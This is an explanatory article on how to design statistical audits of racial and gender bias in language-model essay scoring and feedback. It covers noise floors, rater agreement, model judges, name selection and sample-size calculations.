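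When the researchers reran an identical prompt that included the patient's race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids 17.9 per cent of the time, which is the noise floor. When they also changed the patient's identity, the decision changed 19.3 per cent of the time. Because nearly a fifth of decisions change on a plain rerun, a similar rate after an identity swap is no evidence of bias.

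It is no evidence of fairness either. Suppose a model decides whether essays pass, and the chance of passing is 90 per cent under name A and 80 per cent under name B. Two runs under name A disagree when one passes the essay and the other fails it, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. Two runs under name B disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. One run under each name disagrees 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent of the time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that for any yes-or-no decision this last figure is the average of the two noise floors plus the square of the difference in probability:

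0.26 = (0.18 + 0.32)/2 + (0.9 − 0.8)²

Name B lowers the pass rate by ten percentage points, but it raises the share of changed decisions only one percentage point above the average floor. The direction of the changes is much more revealing. Among 200 essays, about 36 would pass only under name A and 16 only under name B, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

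The auditor also has to measure the noise floor under both names. If every essay passed under name B, the results for the two names would differ on only 10 per cent of essays. This is well below name A's noise floor of 18 per cent, even though the model favours name B.

The noise floor varies too much to borrow from another study. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent for clinical decisions by six models. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. But a model on a commercial service still gave conflicting decisions in 2.3 per cent of comparisons at that setting.

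Some software lets the researcher fix the random draws with a number called a seed. With the same seed for both patients, changing the identity altered only 5.7 per cent of Gemma's opioid decisions. Comparing this with the floor of 17.9 per cent would be misleading, because that floor came from different seeds. The same prompt with the same seed should always give the same answer, so the 5.7 per cent probably reflects the change in the text. But a change unrelated to race might have the same effect.

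A harmless edit, such as the synonyms suggested for the gender audit, is a better comparison. *Compared to What?* reports a medical test in which a model changed 14.9 per cent of its answers when researchers changed the patient's gender and 14.1 per cent when they reworded a sentence. In another medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests of patients' gender and writing style showed a significantly larger effect than rewording. This comparison can still detect bias, since it showed a clear effect of gender when models inferred people's occupations from biographies.

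### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, mostly on 50 cases written by a clinician. After they corrected for all 1,386 comparisons with a White man, none was significant. When they instead corrected separately for the seven comparisons within each model, setting and outcome, six of the 1,386 were significant, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in opioid offers came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Whether the audit reported any significant differences therefore depended on which tests the researchers corrected together, a choice they did not preregister. Researchers should make this choice before seeing the results.

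The evidence for equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the 50 cases, the equivalence tests ruled out any difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, but for offering an opioid they ruled out only differences larger than 16 percentage points. An earlier round with six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. About half of the model settings also offered White men opioids at least 95 per cent of the time, so they could hardly have offered them to other patients more often.

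A null result can also come from a task that requires no judgement. In a pilot, the descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, while the other two copied it in 61 and 83 per cent of responses. The researchers removed the rating because a copied number can't show bias. An essay audit could have the same problem if the prompt included a previous mark.

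One badly chosen reference name can make a model look biased. Gemma appeared to rate everyone else's pain 0.13 points higher than a White man's when the White man was named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher when he was named Todd Walsh.

### Language models as essay raters

In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) evaluated 12 language models with the methods that testing organisations use to check human markers. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays from American schools. The data don't include the students' race or gender, so the study can't measure bias, but it shows how marking errors could distort an estimate of it.

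The models differed greatly in how harshly they marked. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. Agreement statistics barely reflected this difference, since every model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores.

A model's constant severity or generosity cancels out when it marks both essays in a matched pair, but not when one model marks the essays under name A and another marks those under name B. Severity also affects which students would fail because of a biased score. If a name lowers a score by ten points, it changes the result only for essays that would otherwise pass by less than ten points, and these are different essays under a harsher model. Of all the Brazilian essays, 56 per cent had a passing score from human markers but would have failed under one of the most severe models.

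Severity may also depend on the essay's quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh to strong ones, but on another set the pattern was reversed. In an audit that compares different students' essays, harshness toward strong essays can look like bias against whichever group writes better ones, an error that matched pairs avoid. This may have happened when GPT-4o scored Asian American students' essays.

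A halo effect occurs when a marker's overall impression of an essay influences the separate scores for grammar, argument and so on. At first, the models seemed more prone to it than trained human markers. The difference disappeared when Sunkavalli had the models score the same traits on the same essays as the humans, so it is unclear whether models are more prone to the effect.

The halo effect makes it harder to locate a bias. If a name lowers the score a model gives for grammar, the score for argument may fall too. Gaps in five sub-scores may therefore all come from one bias. Requesting each sub-score in a separate prompt roughly halved the halo effect in six of the cheaper models.

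Reliability was less of a problem, since one or two runs were enough for a model to give fairly consistent scores, but averaging more runs did not make them accurate. On three of the four English sets, no model came closer to the human scores than two trained markers came to each other. In a bias audit, random variation makes the gap between names less certain without shifting it in either direction. Repeated runs reduce that uncertainty, but they can't remove a consistent bias. A model could give perfectly reliable scores while taking half a point off every essay under name B.

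Changes between versions are a greater threat. All five updates that Sunkavalli examined significantly changed how harshly the models marked. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the Brazilian scores by 133 points on average, while an update to one of Amazon's models raised them by 125. The provider also withdrew access to another model during the study.

If an auditor ran the essays with White names before such an update and those with Black names after it, the update alone could create a gap of more than 100 points. Alternating the names throughout the audit prevents this. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five changes. An update could also change the gap between names, and only a new audit of the updated model would show that.

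## Building an audit of model feedback

Suppose a school district uses an AI tool to comment on eighth-grade essays and wants to know whether the comments depend on a student's apparent race. Before seeing any results, the auditor should choose one main question with a measurable answer. In this example, the question is whether the tool gives a boy with a typically Black name less say over how to revise his essay than it gives a boy with a typically White name. This question is about tone, which is harder to measure than a score.

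### Essays, names and prompts

The auditor should use real student essays that range from weak to strong. People are especially lenient about weak work, and a model may be too, but an audit of weak essays alone would reveal little about feedback on the rest of the class's work. The essays should also cover several topics, because the distinctive words in the Stanford audit's comments varied considerably by topic. The auditor should leave out essays that mention the writer's race or family history, because they may make no sense under some names.

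The demographic cue should be information the tool normally receives. If the tool receives only a name at the top of the essay, the audit should change only that name. If it also receives school records, the audit needs a second part that varies the record. Each group needs about ten names that suggest a similar social class and generation. The auditor should also check that both people and the model associate the names with the intended group.

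The auditor should copy the exact request that the tool sends to the model, including any instructions the teacher never sees. If teachers write their own prompts in a chatbot, the auditor can collect a sample of real ones and use the same prompt for both versions of each essay. The auditor should generate each comment in a fresh session and alternate the names throughout the audit.

The temperature should also stay at its usual setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce random variation. Suppose the chance that a comment mentions missing evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the essays. At a temperature of zero, the tool would always mention missing evidence when that chance was above half and never when it was below. The variance between essays would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the tool would not reduce it.

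### Two comments on one essay

Here are two invented 40-word comments on the same letter to a principal, which argues that community service should be compulsory.

| Name on the essay | Comment |
|---|---|
| Connor | Your position is clear from the start. In the second paragraph, you claim that volunteering improves grades but give no evidence. What could you add to convince a doubtful principal? Some students work after school. How could you answer them? |
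| Jamal | Great job, Jamal! Your story is powerful, and I love your passion. You must add a fact to the second paragraph to show that volunteering improves grades. You must also correct the spelling of "community". Keep up the wonderful work! |

Jamal's comment is warmer, but it tells him what to do and does not mention the students who work after school. How an audit measures tone determines whether it detects these differences.

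### Counting praise and criticism

The simplest measure, compliments minus criticisms, gives −1 for Connor (one compliment and two criticisms) and +2 for Jamal (four compliments and two criticisms). These scores show that Jamal's comment is more favourable, but not that he missed a piece of advice, because a spelling correction replaced it in the count of criticisms.

A program can do some of the counting by searching for phrases. Du and colleagues calculated a supportiveness score for the gender audit by subtracting controlling phrases from supportive ones and dividing by the number of words:

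S = (supportive phrases − controlling phrases) / total words

If "could you" counts as supportive and "you must" as controlling, Connor's comment scores 2/40, or 0.05, and Jamal's scores −0.05, so Jamal's comment is less favourable by this measure. The two counts disagree because one measures warmth and the other control. An audit that reported only one of them as "tone" would be misleading.

Counting phrases takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't account for context. A program might count "you must be proud of this" as controlling. It would probably also miss the second criticism of Connor's essay, which is a question and contains no negative words.

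### A codebook based on agentic feedback

Human readers can take context into account if they have a codebook, a set of written rules for classifying comments. Research on "agentic" feedback, which gives students information they can use but leaves the revision to them, provides a good basis for the rules on student control. In Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish*, the psychologist Camilla Griffiths describes a 2023 study of agentic feedback that she conducted with Lisel Murdock-Perriera and Jennifer Eberhardt.

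The researchers collected comments and edits by 139 American teachers and classified them by how much agency they gave the student. Agentic feedback would, for example, explain that a topic sentence should signal what the paragraph is about and ask the student to rework it, rather than rewrite it for them. The researchers then showed samples to 1,260 middle-school and high-school students. The students thought that agentic feedback would take more work to act on but offered more choice. Students, particularly Black students, also saw it as a sign that the teacher believed they could improve.

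A codebook for the audit could include the following items.

| Item | Rule | Connor | Jamal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Count each favourable remark | 1 | 4 |
| Criticism of content | Count each problem with argument, evidence or structure | 2 | 1 |
| Criticism of mechanics | Count each problem with spelling, grammar or punctuation | 0 | 1 |
| Agency | Rate each suggestion from 0 to 2 and take the average | 2 | 1 |

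A suggestion gets 0 for agency if the comment makes the correction itself, 1 if it tells the student what to change, and 2 if it explains the problem and lets the student decide how to solve it. Both of Connor's suggestions get 2 and both of Jamal's get 1. Overall, the codes show that Jamal received more praise than Connor, less advice about his argument and less say over the revision.

Agency is the main outcome in this audit because students' reactions give some reason to think it matters. A gap of 0.1 points would mean, for example, that one suggestion in ten tells the student what to change instead of letting them decide. But a higher agency rating is not always better, since a student who can't yet write a topic sentence may learn more from seeing one. Coding captures only what the codebook's rules cover, so readers should be able to record anything else they notice.

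### Do the readers agree?

At least two people should independently code a sample of the comments. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because readers often agree by chance. Suppose two readers each decide that 80 per cent of comments criticise the essay's content, and they agree on 85 per cent. If they had decided at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

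κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means the readers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

In *Developing Feedback Taxonomy for Math*, three researchers and three experienced maths teachers classified 100 comments that teachers had written on students' work. Lee, Baral and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa for more than two raters.

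| Feature of the comment | Researchers | Teachers | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Question | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Criticism | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Negative emotion | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Hint | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The readers recognised praise fairly consistently, but not discouragement, which an audit of tone most needs to detect. The researchers agreed about discouragement no more often than chance, while the teachers did better. Lee and colleagues had encouraged the readers to rely on their own interpretations, so training and practice on shared examples should improve agreement. Kappa can also be low simply because a feature is rare. Still, the results support including teachers among the readers and reporting agreement for each item separately.

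Random disagreement makes a gap harder to detect. If readers miss a fifth of all criticisms regardless of which name the tool saw, a true gap of 0.5 criticisms will look like 0.4.

### Hiding the student's identity

Rating errors that depend on the name do more damage than random ones. Suppose the tool's comments average 1.5 for agency under both names, but a reader who knows that a comment was for Jamal rates it 0.1 lower. The audit will show a gap of 0.1 that the tool did not create. If the tool's comments for Jamal had averaged 0.1 higher, the reader's bias would have cancelled the difference and the tool would have looked fair.

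A reader who thinks Black students need more encouragement may also regard "Great job, Jamal!" as appropriate and not record it as unusual praise. A model acting as judge could have the same bias, particularly if its training resembled the tool's.

The auditor should therefore replace names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before anyone rates the comments. Other phrases can reveal the student's identity. Tan and colleagues report that in the Stanford audit, GPT-3.5 encouraged a student labelled Black to think about how service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". Changing this to "young leaders" hides the student's race but also deletes evidence of bias. Before the auditor removes such references, someone who does not rate tone should count them, and the audit should report them as a separate outcome.

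The auditor can check the masking by asking the readers to guess which group each name belonged to. If they do no better than chance, their expectations about race are very unlikely to have affected the comparison. Better guesses may mean that a cue remained after masking, or that the tone of the feedback revealed the group.

### A second model as judge

One reader would need 33 hours to read 1,000 comments at two minutes each. A second language model can apply the codebook to all of them, and unlike a phrase counter, it can detect implied criticism, as in "How could you answer them?"

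The question given to the judge has to be specific. A judge asked which comment is "better" must weigh warmth against advice, and different judges may weigh them differently. Having the judge rate one comment at a time is safer. If it compares two comments directly, it should do so in both orders, because the order can change the verdict.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well language model judges reflect human opinion. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Agreement between a model's verdicts and the users' votes, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, with a median of 0.22.

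These figures probably make the judges look worse than they are. The researchers left out pairs that users considered equally good, but the judges could still declare ties, which counted as disagreements. Each pair also had only one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. But the choice of judge clearly mattered. The correlation between a judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

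A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its verdict when the researchers repeated a comparison three times, yet its kappa with the users was only 0.30. Adding a second judge does not fully solve the problem, because the two models whose verdicts were closest to the users' shared their only wrong conclusion about which of two chatbots users preferred. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

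In a bias audit, those labels should cover comments written under both names, because a judge that agrees well with people overall may still make different errors for each group. Suppose the judge's ratings show an agency gap of 0.10 over all the comments. On a random sample that teachers also rated, the gap is 0.12 in the judge's ratings and 0.07 in the teachers'. The judge seems to overestimate the gap by 0.05, so the corrected estimate is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. This correction is uncertain, especially if the sample is small.

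### Distance between embeddings

Embedding distance can reveal changes that no one thought to put in the codebook. The auditor should compare the distance between names with the distance between reruns. Suppose that, with the names removed, comments for Connor and Jamal are on average 0.20 apart, two comments for Connor are 0.15 apart and two for Jamal are 0.17 apart. The excess is

0.20 − (0.15 + 0.17)/2 = 0.04

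This suggests that the name changed the comments, but the excess distance would be the same if Connor and Jamal had swapped comments. Embedding distance also doesn't separate content from tone, so it is most useful for finding the pairs of comments that differ most so that people can read them.

The table summarises how the measures would apply to the two invented comments.

| Measure | Result for the pair | Main strength | Main weakness |
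|---|---|---|---|
| Praise minus criticism | Jamal's is more favourable | Simple to explain | Treats a spelling correction and a missing argument as equal |
| Phrase count | Connor's is less controlling | Cheap and repeatable | Ignores context |
| Codebook with human readers | Jamal gets more praise, less advice on content and less agency | Separates the differences | Slow, and readers disagree about negative tone |
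| Model as judge | Depends on the question | Can apply a codebook to every comment | May be biased itself |
| Embedding distance | The comments differ | Can detect unexpected changes | Gives no direction |

The best combination for this audit is to have a model judge the feedback using the codebook, check its judgments against teachers' ratings, and use embedding distance to search for anything the codebook missed.

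### How many essays?

The number of essays depends on the smallest gap the district cares about and on two kinds of variation. The name may matter more on some essays than on others, and the tool's comments also vary when nothing changes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation between reruns prediction noise. Miller gives a formula that includes both:

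n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of essays, K is the number of runs under each name, and δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. The variance of the name's true effect between essays is ω², and the variance between reruns is σ_A² under one name and σ_B² under the other. For a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

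Suppose δ is 0.1 points of agency, ω² is 0.04 and the rerun variance is 0.16 under each name. With one run per name,

n = 2.80² × (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 283 essays, rounded up.

Running each essay more often reduces the number of essays but increases the number of calls to the model.

| Runs under each name | Essays | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 566 |
| 2 | 157 | 628 |
| 4 | 95 | 760 |
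| 10 | 57 | 1,140 |

Reruns reduce only the random variation in the comments, while new essays also reduce the variation between essays. If essays are plentiful, as in public collections, it is better to use more essays and run most of them once. Reruns make sense for a teacher with only 100 essays. Even with unlimited reruns, the audit would need at least 32 essays.

The auditor can estimate the variances with a pilot, for example 30 essays with five runs under each name. Suppose the rerun variance is 0.16 under each name, and the difference between an essay's two averages has a variance of 0.104 across essays. Rerun variation accounts for (0.16 + 0.16)/5 = 0.064 of this, which leaves 0.04 for ω². If readers or a judge rate the pilot comments, the rerun variance includes their random errors, as it should.

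Yes-or-no outcomes usually need many more essays. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with rates of 65 and 60 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 between the paired results. If these rates were the shares of comments that criticise the essay's evidence under two names, the formula would require about 1,030 essays. The paper also warns that common power calculators can give half the correct sample size for paired designs like this one.

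### How many names?

The calculation so far covers only the particular names in the audit. To draw a conclusion about Black and White names in general, the auditor also has to allow for differences between names within each group. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 points. With m names in each group, they add an uncertainty to the gap of

√(0.05²/m + 0.05²/m)

With one name per group, this is 0.07 points, and adding essays does not reduce it. Using ten names per group reduces it to 0.02 points.

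An auditor who uses one name per group and ignores this uncertainty can easily reach a false conclusion. With 283 essays, the standard error from the essays alone is 0.036. Even if the model treated Black and White names equally on average, the ordinary test would show a significant difference between Connor and Jamal about 38 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. The difference between those two names would often be real, but it would not reflect a difference between the groups.

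The next table shows how many essays would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.1-point gap between the groups, accounting for both sources of uncertainty.

| Names per group | Uncertainty from names | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 0.032 | About 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.022 | About 470 |
| 20 | 0.016 | About 350 |

Many audits use few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested models with profiles of founders from six origin groups and repeated each of 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. But each group had only three female and three male names, which the paper acknowledges is a small number for comparing origins. More repetitions would not have made up for having so few names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used five names for each combination of race and gender and checked whether leaving out any one name changed the results.

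A reasonable design for the district would use 480 essays and ten names per group. Each essay would appear once under a randomly chosen Black name and once under a randomly chosen White name, with each name on 48 essays, for a total of 960 calls. Rerunning 100 of the essays under the same two names would add 200 calls and provide the noise floor and the rerun distances for the embeddings.

### The analysis plan

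Before collecting the comments, the auditor should publish the codebook, the main outcome and the method of analysis. The main result is the average difference in agency between the two versions of each essay, with a standard error that allows for variation across both essays and names. Repeated runs on one essay do not count as separate essays. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions rather than individual rewordings. It also cites evidence that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

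The plan should also include an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.1 points in either direction. In this design, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.06 points either side of the estimate. The audit could therefore rule out a gap of 0.1 points only if it measured one below about 0.04. A measured gap of 0.05 would be inconclusive, because it would be neither statistically significant nor small enough to pass the test.

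Before the main audit, the auditor can run the analysis on two sets of comments written under the same names, which should show no gap. The auditor can also reword some comments to create a disparity, for example by changing "What could you add?" to "You must add a fact", and check whether the readers and the judge detect it.

Praise, criticism of content and the other items are secondary outcomes and need correction for multiple testing. Word lists are also secondary, and the auditor should choose the words from one half of the essays and measure them in the other half.

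A district that compares more than two groups can also mistake chance variation for bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that the range between the highest and lowest of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two, even if all of them vary only by chance. For normally distributed scores, it is 2.25 times as large on average. In an earlier draft, the researchers had compared a range over six groups with the difference between two reruns and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity, although chance would produce almost all of it.

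### Does the difference matter to students?

An audit can show that Jamal gets comments that are less agentic than Connor's, but not that Jamal learns less as a result. The agentic feedback study doesn't show an effect on learning either. Its students judged samples of teachers' comments and imagined receiving them on their own work, so it measured their perceptions, not how well they revised an essay. The agentic comments may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as length.

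Only a study with students can show whether the difference in tone matters. Each student would write an essay, and the tool would comment on it once under a Black name and once under a White name. The researchers would remove the name from the comments and randomly choose which one each student received, regardless of the student's race. They would record whether the student revised the essay, have teachers who don't know which comment the student received grade the revisions, and ask students whether they thought the reader believed in them.

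Such a study needs more participants than the audit needs essays, because a student can't revise the same essay afresh after seeing a second set of comments. The study would need about 390 students in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the quality of the revisions. Black and White students may also react differently to the same comment, as they did in the experiments on wise feedback, so estimating the effect for Black students alone would take about 390 Black students in each group. Teachers should check the comments first so that the experiment doesn't give any student harmful feedback.

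The district can act on some differences without waiting for such a study. If the tool regularly points out a gap in Connor's argument but not the same gap in Jamal's, Jamal misses advice the tool could have given him, and that is reason enough to fix the tool. The case for replacing "you must" with "you could" is weaker until someone shows that students revise better when they read "you could".
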